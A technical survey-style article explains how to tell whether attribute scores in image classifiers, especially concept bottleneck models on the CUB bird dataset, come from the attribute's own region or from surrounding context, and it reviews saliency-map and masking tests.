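# Separating Contextual from Direct Evidence in Attribute-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers

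## What direct and contextual evidence for an attribute are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a class, such as a species of bird. An attribute-based explanation gives the reasons for that choice as named visual properties, called attributes. For example, the classifier chose "red-winged blackbird" because it found a red wing and a black crown. Suppose the blackbird sits behind reeds that cover its wing, and the model still gives "red wing" a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a good guess about the bird, which very probably does have a red wing, but it is wrong as an account of what the model found in the picture, because no red wing is visible there.

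Trained models do behave like this. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the tail of a bird in a photograph, and the model's prediction of the tail's colour did not change. They conclude that such models infer the colour of a tail from the body or the head. (Much of this literature calls attributes "concepts", which is why the word turns up in so many titles.)

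### From image to attribute to class

An attribute-based explanation has two links. The first runs from the image to the attribute score, the number a model gives for the presence of an attribute, and the second runs from the attribute scores to the class. Context can enter at either link. An explanation that cites a red wing, for example, is true only if the wing itself produced the "red wing" score and that score influenced the choice of class.

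The concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes the links most explicit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k attribute scores and f turns those scores into a class. Because f receives nothing else, a user can overwrite a score, say by setting "red wing" to zero, and see whether the class changes, which the paper calls an intervention. Koh and colleagues trained f and g in three ways: separately, with f learning from the true attribute labels; one after the other, with f learning from the scores that g produces; and jointly, on a weighted sum of class errors and attribute errors. In joint training, the class errors also affect g, so its attribute scores can drift towards whatever separates the classes.

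A variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives the class predictor a vector for each attribute instead of a single number. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes two vectors for each attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", and derives from them a probability p that the attribute is present. The class predictor then receives the mixture p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector). The design adds this capacity because lists of attributes are usually incomplete, and a CBM confined to an incomplete list loses accuracy. But the user inspects p, not the vector. Two images can have the same p for "red wing" and different vectors, and the difference may encode the reeds, in which case context enters at the second link.

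Many classifiers have no attribute layer. For these, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the attribute, but the network may not use that information.

### What counts as direct and what as context

Direct evidence is image content that shows the attribute itself. For "red wing", it is the visible wing. The attribute region is the part of the image where the attribute is visible, and an annotator can mark it with an outline, a box or a single point. Contextual evidence is image content that co-occurs with the attribute but does not show it.

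Some context comes from the scene. Red-winged blackbirds live in marshes, so cattails raise the odds of a red wing. Other context comes from other parts of the same object, such as a glossy black body. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. A CEM correctly predicted the shade of a lamp and the leg of a cat, but the maps of what drove the two scores peaked on the lamp's stem and on the background behind the cat. The remaining context consists of class cues, which identify the species as a whole. A model can recognise a blackbird by its silhouette and then give a high score to every attribute typical of blackbirds. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "curved beak" score of this kind, which tracks the species and does not depend on the beak.

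A head can be both a co-occurring part and a class cue. It acts as a co-occurring part if it still helps predict the attribute once the species is known. For example, mottled plumage on the head may go with a duller wing patch among young males of one species, which is a correlation between parts. A head silhouette that all members of the species share is only a class cue, because it helps identify the species but adds no information once the species is known.

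These definitions depend on what the image content shows, whereas Raman and colleagues define an attribute's "local region" as a minimal set of features that suffices to predict the attribute fully. The two approaches usually pick out the same pixels. But if every bird with a red wing also has a black head, and no other bird does, a patch of the head suffices to predict the red wing and would count as the wing's local region under their wording. They avoid this problem in their experiments by taking regions from human annotations.

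### One score, two kinds of evidence

A constructed example shows why the source of a score cannot be determined from the score alone. Suppose one bird in five has a red wing, so the prior probability is 0.2 and the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In image A, reeds cover the wing, so the wing region does not change the odds, but the marsh and the black body multiply them by 40. In image B, the wing is visible and multiplies the odds by 40, while the rest of the picture is equally likely whether or not the bird has a red wing. In both images the final odds are 0.25 × 40 = 10, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

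Image C shows a different bird in the same marsh. It has the same black body, but its wing is clearly brown. The brown wing divides the odds by 40, which cancels the factor of 40 from the context.

| Image | Wing multiplies odds by | Context multiplies odds by | Score from both | Score from wing alone | Score from context alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wing hidden | 1 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
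| B: wing visible, context neutral | 40 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| C: brown wing, context as in A | 1/40 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.91 |

A user can tell A from B by the last two columns, but not by the fourth alone. Most methods in this field try to estimate something like those two columns for a real network, whose multipliers are not given.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds given the image = log prior odds + log multiplier from the wing + log multiplier from context

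In natural logarithms, images A and B both come to −1.39 + 3.69 = 2.30. A score can be split this way into a direct share and a contextual share only under conditional independence, which means that the look of the wing must carry no information about the context among birds with red wings, and likewise among birds without them. Real birds violate this condition because the exact shade of a red wing is a clue to the species, and the species determines how the head looks.

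In the extreme case, wing and head carry the same information. Either one alone multiplies the odds by 40, and both together still multiply them by 40, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 1,600. Whichever one is counted first gets all the credit. So "70 percent of this score is contextual" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to count the overlap.

### Why training data can leave the question open

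The multipliers in the table were given. A network has to learn them, and the training data may not determine them. Suppose the training photographs that show a red wing are exactly those that show a black body. A function that depends only on the wing and one that depends only on the body then give identical outputs on every training photograph, so they have the same training error, as does any blend of the two. In statistical terms, the function is not identifiable from such data. The function the network learns depends on its architecture and on what it learns most easily. Researchers on visual attributes had encountered this problem well before CBMs.

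New photographs from the same source do not help separate direct from contextual evidence, since they contain the same coincidence. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still reach high attribute accuracy if the validation images are skewed. Their bird models got only about 3 percent of attribute labels wrong, but that error rate alone does not establish whether the models used the birds' wings at all.

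Known attributes can predict a target attribute even when the correlation between them is imperfect. Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about a model that already predicts some attributes without error. Suppose that each of s values of those attributes determines the target attribute with probability at least 1 − α, and that each value occurs in at least a share β of images. Then some predictor that uses only the known attributes, and ignores the target's own pixels, has an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the bound is about 0.08. The second term is the probability that none of the ten values occurs in an image. It assumes that the values occur independently, which bird attributes do not, so the true error could be larger. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and experiments are needed to determine whether training finds it.

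A related ambiguity has been studied in neuro-symbolic models, in which a network extracts concepts and a logical rule turns them into a label. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses "reasoning shortcuts", where a model reaches high accuracy through concepts with unintended meanings. For example, a network might learn handwritten digits only from the sums of pairs, where the only pairs are 0 with 1 and 0 with 2. If it reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, it gets every sum right. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this kind of ambiguity with one labelled image per digit. This works because a picture of a 2 contains nothing else. A photograph labelled "red wing" also contains a head, a body and a marsh, so more labels of the same sort don't resolve the ambiguity. The problem is hard to solve even in neuro-symbolic models. *Shortcuts and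 Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a model must recover the intended concepts, and finds that existing methods often fail to meet them, even with several remedies combined.

Annotators can help distinguish direct from contextual evidence by marking the attribute region. Yan and colleagues point out that a label for a whole image indicates whether a property is present, but not which evidence should support the prediction. A region annotation adds this information but is not sufficient, because the features at one location in a deep network can encode content from elsewhere in the image. A map of evidence can therefore peak on the wing while the score still depends on the head.

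Researchers can also alter images by covering or repainting the wing, or by moving the bird. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one category of place during training and reshuffled the pairings at test time. CBMs performed better than ordinary classifiers. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each attribute, so each attribute had appeared against several backgrounds. The experiment provides evidence only about the scene, because moving the whole bird leaves correlations between its parts intact.

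Sometimes the data already contain exceptions to the correlation, like image C. A model that uses the wing and a model that uses the context make different predictions for such an image, and the label penalises the wrong prediction only if the label itself is correct.

### The CUB birds and their two kinds of label

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, gathered from Flickr. Crowdworkers answered 28 questions about each photograph, such as the colour of the belly, and their answers fill in 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers per photograph also clicked on 15 body parts and recorded whether each was visible. The median click became the part's keypoint. A wing's keypoint marks one spot without outlining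 the wing, so anyone who wants to cover the wing must decide how far it extends.

The attribute answers are noisy because each came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 attributes.

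The same 112 attributes therefore have two kinds of label. A class-level label is the outcome of the vote and is shared by all images of a species. An image-level label is a worker's original answer for one photograph, along with the worker's certainty, from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). According to Saralajew and colleagues, the two labels disagree on roughly one in five image-attribute pairs.

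Koh and colleagues regard the class-level labels as mostly accurate, except when a part is hidden or when birds of the same species differ by sex or age. These exceptions are the valuable images for separating direct from contextual evidence, but the majority vote mislabels them. If most photographs of red-winged blackbirds show males, a streaked brown female is also labelled "red wing", and so is a male hidden behind reeds. On those images, a model that relies on the wing is marked wrong, while a model that relies on the species is marked right. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model that identifies the species can reach 100 percent attribute accuracy by looking up the species in a table. Class-level labelling therefore creates the perfect coincidence that the previous section presented as a thought experiment.

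### Attributes without a clear region

The definition of direct evidence assumes that the attribute is visible at a particular place in the image. Several kinds of attribute do not fit this assumption well.

Hidden parts are the most common case, and they make the attribute name ambiguous. If "red wing" describes the bird, the score of 0.91 in image A is correct, and the model can reach it only through context. If it describes the photograph, the correct answer is that the wing is not visible. CBM research on CUB has used both readings, sometimes within one study. Koh and colleagues trained on class-level labels, which mark a covered wing as red. But when they simulated a user correcting scores at test time, they set every attribute that was not visible to zero, whatever its class-level label. An explanation of what a model found in an image needs to treat the attribute as a description of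 the photograph.

Attributes of the whole image raise the opposite difficulty. The region for "outdoor scene" is the entire picture, so there is no context outside it and no contextual evidence to separate from direct evidence. Under Raman and colleagues' definition, every model trivially respects the locality of such an attribute, and they exclude these attributes from their study.

The meaning of some attributes depends on the surroundings. In *Position*, a paper against explaining vision models without context, Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024) give the example of a silver hoop, which could be a ring or a bracelet until something of known size appears beside it. Similarly, for "medium-sized", a common attribute for birds, a twig next to the bird helps show its size, so the twig is part of the direct evidence even though it isn't part of the bird. Relations also depend on more than one object.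 Flowers are in a vase only if they stand inside it, so the region for "in a vase" has to include both the flowers and the vase. An attribute's meaning should determine its region, even when that region is large or includes several objects.

### Is context legitimate evidence?

Tomaszewska and Biecek argue that context often makes a label correct, and that explanations go wrong by leaving it out. An empty room with one chair could be almost any kind of room, but a blackboard makes it a classroom. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a physician, while a person being touched by one is probably the patient. To show the failure in practice, they fine-tuned two networks to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in street scenes, then applied five popular methods that highlight influential pixels. One method highlighted the nearest vehicle, but none of the results made clear that distance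 mattered. The same highlights could have come from a model that tells cars from planes.

This is a good argument about class labels, but it does not carry over to attribute scores. "Classroom, because of the blackboard" names evidence that the model used and that is in the picture. But in "Blackbird, because of the red wing", the wing is absent from the picture, and the explanation omits the marsh and the black body that the model relied on. Anyone persuaded by Tomaszewska and Biecek should want the explanation to name the marsh itself, which requires first separating it from the wing.

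A more direct defence of context is that it makes scores more accurate. A birdwatcher who infers the colour of a covered wing is usually right too, but would not claim to have seen it. Raman and colleagues answer that the resulting predictor may well be accurate but no longer supports an explanation, because its score reflects a correlation and not the presence of the attribute. The predictor also becomes fragile when things outside the attribute region change. A further problem is that the explanation is circular when the context consists of class cues. The model identifies the species and infers the red wing from it, and the explanation then cites the red wing as the reason for identifying the species.

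Saralajew and colleagues argue that contextual evidence can also undermine users' corrections, though they don't test interventions directly. The class predictor learns what a "curved beak" score means from the scores it receives in training. If those scores track the species, it learns to treat "curved beak" as evidence of species. When a user sees a straight beak and lowers the score, the prediction then changes in a way that no longer reflects what the user saw. Koh and colleagues did test interventions on CUB, and corrections improved accuracy substantially. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument, because the corrected values for visible parts were class-level labels. Supplying a model with the typical attributes of the right species ought to help it name the species, whether or not its scores have anything to do with beaks.

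Contextual inference is legitimate, and for someone searching a photo archive for red-winged birds, 0.91 is the better answer for image A. It is misleading only when an explanation presents the attribute as seen in the image when it was inferred from context.

### Contextual evidence and leakage

Papers on CBMs often discuss contextual evidence together with leakage, which is class information that attribute scores carry beyond what the named attributes express. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another. Task leakage occurs when the model's representation Ĉ of an attribute carries more information about the class Y than the attribute's true label C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Leakage between attributes occurs when the representation of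 one attribute carries more information about a second attribute than the first attribute's label does.

Leakage concerns how much information a score carries, while contextual evidence concerns which pixels the score came from, and either can occur without the other. If a model recognises the species and then outputs the class-level label, exactly 0 or 1, for each attribute, its scores carry exactly as much information about the class as the labels do. There is no leakage by this definition, but all of the model's evidence is contextual. A second model might use only the wing and give 0.91 to a scarlet wing and 0.97 to a crimson one. If the shade distinguishes two species, these scores leak class information, all of which comes from the attribute region. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists the two as separate limitations,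 although in practice a score that draws on the whole bird will often show both.

The difference matters for the defence of leakage that gives Espinosa Zarlenga's paper its title. If the attribute list for a set of animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to the list cannot reliably identify reptiles, and its representations may need extra information for the model to be accurate and respond well to corrections. This is a reason to tolerate scores that carry more information than their names express, but it does not justify a "red wing" score based on the marsh. A model that passes a test for leakage may still produce such a score.

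## Tests that locate or remove the region showing the attribute

To find out which pixels a "red wing" score came from, researchers usually either map the image areas that influenced the score and check whether the map peaks on the wing, or cover the wing and measure how far the score falls. The map is inferred from the network's internal calculations. Covering the wing, known as a removal test, produces a real change in the score, but it also gives the network an image unlike those in its training data.

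### Computing a saliency map for an attribute

A saliency map gives each position in an image a number for how much it influences a model's output. Researchers designed most saliency methods for class scores, but the same calculations work for attribute scores. The simplest method takes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel's value changes slightly.

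Grad-CAM, the most common method in this literature, works with coarser units. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid, often only 7 or 14 cells wide, that records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. To map the score s for "red wing", Grad-CAM goes through these steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of a late layer. Let B_v(i, j) be the value of map v at cell (i, j).
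2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to every one of these values.
3. Average the gradients over all cells of map v. This gives one weight, α_v, for the whole map.
4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_v α_v × B_v(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the grid M to the size of the photograph.

The peak of the enlarged map is its brightest point. If the peak lies on the wing, people usually infer that the wing produced the score.

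### Early maps of wings and legs

The early maps for CBMs were discouraging. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained CBMs on the CUB bird dataset and mapped several attributes back onto the photographs. They used plain gradients and two refinements, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image, here random noise, to the photograph. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

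The same thing happened in a jointly trained model and in one whose attribute predictor never received class errors, so joint training cannot be the whole cause. Both models learned from class-level labels, which could be. But the evidence was a few example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to CBMs. The work is now mainly of historical interest because later researchers measured what it had observed.

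### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced example pictures with a count. For an attribute c and an image x that has it, they compute a saliency map, enlarge it to the size of the image and find the peak. They then draw a window of 90 by 90 pixels centred on the peak. The image counts as a hit if the annotated part lies inside the window. The concept trustworthiness score (CTS) is the average hit rate:

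CTS = (1/C) × Σ_c [ (1/|I_c|) × Σ_{x in I_c} hit(c, x) ]

Here C is the number of attributes, I_c is the set of images that have attribute c, and hit(c, x) is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The formula averages hits within each attribute first, so a rare attribute counts as much as a common one.

Huang and colleagues ran this benchmark on CUB, using only attributes that belong to a body part. They cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it so that even a small bird would not fit entirely inside the window. They tested the ordinary CBM and three existing variants on eight backbones, the pretrained networks that extract the image features. A hard CBM passes on each attribute score as 0 or 1. A label-free CBM takes its attribute list from a language model and its training signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. A post-hoc CBM looks for attribute directions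 in an already trained network. The table gives their CTS in percent.

| Backbone | Ordinary CBM | Hard CBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 40.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 16.2 |
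| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

Even these low numbers overstate how well the models locate parts, because a randomly placed peak would also score some hits. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, the window covers (90/224)² of the area, or about 16 percent. A random peak would therefore hit a part near the middle of the image about 16 percent of the time, and a part near the edge less often. The ordinary CBM is not far above that on the five convolutional backbones, and on the last three, which are vision transformers, it does no better than random pointing. Yet with Swin-S, one of these three, it named the species correctly in 81.5 percent of images, its best result on any backbone, so a model can apparently classify accurately without locating the parts better than chance.

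Another possible explanation for the low transformer scores is that the maps fail on transformers even though the attribute predictors work. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for all the existing models because it gave the best results, but a result near chance could still be due to a poor map. Their own model, which computes scores from separate parts of the feature map, reached between 42.4 and 70.5 percent.

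The size of the window also affects the CTS. Yan and colleagues recomputed the score on six datasets, most of which outline or box each part, whereas CUB marks it with a point. They counted a hit if the window touched the attribute region, while Huang and colleagues required the region to lie inside the window. Under the looser rule, a peak on the chin counted as a hit for lipstick. Yan and colleagues therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on how often the peak itself falls inside the region. A label-free CBM reached 91.3 percent on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, but 34.3 percent on CUB. Faces fill most of the frame in CelebA, so a window of that size touches a good share of the features wherever it lands. For regions smaller than 1 percent of the image, the hit rates of three existing models lay between 38.8 and 52.1 percent. A CTS is hard to interpret without the hit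 rate of a random peak under the same rule and on the same parts, and neither paper includes that rate in its main results.

### What can go wrong with the map

Step 3 of Grad-CAM discards information. Suppose a network has a single filter and a grid of two cells. The filter responds with 2 in the upper cell and 3 in the lower cell, and the score equals the upper value. The gradient is 1 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower one, so the average weight is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by this weight and gets 1 for the upper cell and 1.5 for the lower, so the map peaks on a cell that has no influence on the score.

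This also happens in realistic networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG16, a standard image classifier, so that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect its output. They did this by fixing at zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. After training, the network's top five guesses still included the right class for 87.0 percent of test images. They then prepared two sets of 100 pictures, each picture showing two animals of the same class, one of them in the blind strip.

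Grad-CAM highlighted the strip anyway. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the Euclidean norm of the map inside the strip by that of the whole map. The ratio was about 22 percent for Grad-CAM and 29 percent for Grad-CAM++, the variant behind the benchmark above. A uniform map would score about 49 percent, so the maps do respond to what the network uses, but they also highlight pixels it cannot use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that if a simple network with random weights has its lower half disconnected in the same way and has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the disconnected half.

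Many CBMs avoid this error because they average each feature map over the whole grid and compute the attribute score from the averages with one linear layer. Every cell of a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Yan and colleagues, whose model has this form, show that Grad-CAM then recovers the positive part of each cell's contribution to the score, up to a constant factor.

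But even an exact division of the score among cells does not divide it among pixels, because a cell in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image, and in a transformer every patch can exchange information with every other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in an ordinary deep network guarantees that a cell represents the part of the image at the same position. In the blind strip experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to disconnect 9 of the 14 rows of cells to cut off only 24 percent of the image, because the remaining rows also drew on pixels far below them. HiResCAM, a method that skips the averaging in step 3, correctly showed nothing in the blind strip, but it also left blank a further 37 percent of the image that could still influence the output.

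If the map is unreliable, a peak in the wrong place is thus weak evidence of contextual inference. Even an exact map gives only weak evidence of direct inference when it peaks in the right place. An example from Huang and colleagues suggests checking the map by removing the region that shows the attribute. Their ordinary CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4 percent for one bird, and the Grad-CAM map peaked on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7 percent. This result supports the map in this case, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about gradients or cells.

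### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues systematized these tests with three measures of whether a model respects the "locality" of its attributes. Let g(x)_j be the score for attribute j in image x, L_j(x) the attribute region, and k the number of attributes.

Locality leakage = (1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, over all x′ that equal x inside L_j(x)

Locality intervention = (1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, over all images x′ in the dataset that have the same label for attribute j as x

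Relevant masking = (1/k) × Σ_j |g(x with L_j masked)_j − g(x)_j|

Irrelevant masking is computed like relevant masking, but the mask covers another attribute's region, one that does not overlap with L_j(x), and the result is averaged over all such attributes. A model that uses only direct evidence should score high on relevant masking and low on every other measure.

**Locality leakage** tests use an adversarial optimisation procedure that repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the attribute region in whatever direction changes the score most, while the region stays fixed. The name is unrelated to leakage in the sense of surplus class information. Raman and colleagues applied the test to synthetic pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. Each attribute was a statement such as "the shape on the left is a triangle". The shapes were independent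 of each other, so the rest of the picture contained no useful clue.

All the networks learned the task perfectly, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it exceeded 0.9 for the networks with seven layers. Depth affected leakage even when Raman and colleagues held constant the number of parameters or the area that each unit draws on. Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training could not reduce leakage much without also reducing accuracy. Even with a penalty for large changes to the original picture, the procedure found slightly altered pictures with leakage near 1.

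These results show that pixels outside the region can change the score, but not that they do so in ordinary pictures, where the background hasn't been optimised to fool a network. On the synthetic pictures, a network could gain nothing by using context, so the high values there probably reflect the general fragility of deep networks more than any inference from one shape to another.

**Locality intervention** compares real images rather than artificial ones. For an image labelled "red wing", it searches the dataset for the image with the same label whose score differs most. Raman and colleagues varied the share of attribute combinations included in the training data from 25 to 100 percent. With half of the combinations, the measure fell to 0.06 on the pictures with eight shapes and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the attributes were the presence of objects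 such as bowls and spoons. They conclude that varied training data make attribute scores more robust.

That may be true, but the measure does not isolate the influence of context. Two photographs that share the label "red wing" differ in species, background and pose, and they also differ in the wing, which may be scarlet in one and half hidden in the other. A gap between their scores could come from any of this. A small gap is no more informative. If both images have the label c, then

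|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ |g(x′) − c| + |g(x) − c|

so the gap can never exceed the sum of the two scoring errors. Any model that predicts the labels accurately will do well, whatever its evidence. A model that recognises the species and looks up the class-level label would achieve a perfect zero on CUB. The measure is more useful on the synthetic pictures, where the shapes are independent and a model can only be accurate on every combination by using the right position.

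**Masking** removes the region that shows the attribute. On COCO, Raman and colleagues blacked out the box around an object. On CUB, they blacked out the pixels within 0.3 image widths of a part's keypoint, except those closer to another part. They tested an ordinary CBM, a label-free CBM, a CEM and a probabilistic CBM, which represents each attribute as a distribution over vectors.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
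|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the part an attribute describes, such as the tail, changes that attribute's score about as much as hiding another part. On COCO, the ordinary CBM's score for an object changes noticeably more when that object is hidden than when another one is. This difference fits the idea that correlation causes the CUB result, because a spoon is a much weaker clue to a bowl than a bird's head is to its tail.

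The small size of all the CUB figures means less than it seems to, because the formula averages over every attribute, including those the bird does not have. If a bird has a brown tail, its score for "red tail" is already near zero and, even with a perfect model, need not change when the tail is hidden. The formula also uses absolute values, so a score that rises when its evidence is hidden counts the same as one that falls. Later tests avoid both problems by averaging signed drops over only the attributes that are present.

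The measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and probabilistic CBMs, partly because their locality leakage on the synthetic pictures was lower, at 0.724 and 0.635 against 1.000 for an ordinary seven-layer CBM. But in the same results, the ordinary CBM has a relevant masking value of 0.500 and an irrelevant one of 0.052. These are close to ideal if a blank position counts as neither shape, because masking then changes the score only for the shape that was there, which is half of the attributes. The CEM's values are 0.380 and 0.355, so masking the relevant region affected it barely more than masking the others. According to the caption, masking was not evaluated on the synthetic pictures, which is a reason to treat these masking values with some caution. If they are right, the model most open to adversarial pixels also relied most clearly on the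 correct region.

### Deleting regions from label-free models

Label-free CBMs learn attributes without human labels for which images have them. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, LfCBM and VLG-CBM, in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They drew boxes around parts in 300 images from each of three datasets and around skin lesions in 100 images from a fourth. For every attribute that the language model GPT-4o labeled as present, they set all pixels in the box to zero. They then passed the attribute's old and new scores through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and divided the new result by the old one.

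LfCBM kept 87.17 percent of its score on CUB, and VLG-CBM kept 90.36 percent. On a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, they kept 93.59 and 98.67 percent, and on the skin lesions, 80.86 and 88.72 percent. Jeon and colleagues' model kept less on every dataset, with 79.25 percent on CUB. Surprisingly, VLG-CBM kept more than LfCBM even though its training uses an object detector that draws boxes around attributes. The boxes determine which attributes count as present in an image, but they do not constrain which part of the image the network uses as evidence.

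Saralajew and colleagues read these results, together with those of Huang and of Raman and their colleagues, as a sign that attribute scores are insensitive to the attribute region. The percentages probably overstate this insensitivity, because a sigmoid flattens out near 1. Jeon and colleagues also report that the LfCBM scores on CUB fell by 0.11 on average. If that fall leaves 87 percent of the score, a typical score went from about 0.86 to 0.75, and its odds fell from about 6 to 3. The same calculation for VLG-CBM gives a fall in odds from about 8.5 to 4. A score can therefore keep 90 percent of its value while its odds halve. The calculation is rough, since it treats averages as if they were a single image and label-free scores are not calibrated probabilities, but it is still a good reason to report removal tests in log odds.

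Saliency maps of the same models suggested a less severe problem. Jeon and colleagues marked the area where the Grad-CAM map exceeded half of its maximum, and for LfCBM on CUB this area contained the correct part's point 65 percent of the time. But its overlap with the box around the part, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged only 28 percent. A map that highlights the whole bird contains every part of it, so a large area creates the same problem as a large window.

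### What can go wrong with the mask

A black rectangle on a bird is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network's response to it is hard to predict. If the score falls when the wing is covered, the cause may be the missing wing or the unfamiliar image. The mask's colour can also affect the result. For an attribute such as "black wing", a black patch over the wing might raise the score, even though removing the wing should lower it. Raman and colleagues repeated their CUB test with the average pixel value of the training images in place of black, and found the same lack of difference between relevant and irrelevant masks. This makes it less likely that the mask's colour produced their result, although a flat patch of average colour is also unnatural.

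The outline of a mask can reveal the shape of the part it covers. If someone cuts out a forked tail along its edge, the hole is still forked, and a model can use that shape in its prediction. An outline may also reveal the size of a part or the pose of the bird. A plain box or disc reveals less, but it also covers some of the surroundings and so removes contextual evidence along with the direct evidence. A mask that is too small leaves part of the wing visible. Raman and colleagues tested the effect of size by growing a disc over the tail from 1 to 30 percent of the image width. Confident predictions about the tail changed more as the disc grew, but not by much even at the largest size, so leftover tail pixels probably don't explain why those scores were stable.

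The result of a masking test also depends on what is measured. Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant parts for ten groups of attributes and recorded attribute accuracy before and after. Accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold between "absent" and "present". The fall in the "gray forehead" score from 86.4 to 82.7 percent would not change accuracy, and neither would a fall to 55 percent.

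Some researchers instead hide everything except the object. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that masking the background lowered the attribute accuracy of the LD-CBM model by 5.45 percent on CUB, and by 2.75 percent on both CelebA and AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. Like the experiment that pasted birds onto new backgrounds, this one tests only evidence from the scene. The mask may even strengthen one class cue, the bird's silhouette.

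### Why a drop needs a control

Any mask can disturb a network, so a drop in the score means little without a comparison to the drop from a mask elsewhere. Three hypothetical models each give "red wing" a score of 0.90 for the same photograph. The table shows how far each model's score falls when a mask of fixed size covers the wing, a patch of background or the head.

| Model | Drop, wing hidden | Drop, background patch hidden | Drop, head hidden |
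|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Masking the wing lowers P's score the most and Q's the least. But masking a patch of reeds lowers P's score almost as much, so only 0.02 of P's drop is specific to the wing, compared with 0.09 for Q. Q is therefore the model whose score depends on the wing in particular, despite its smaller drop.

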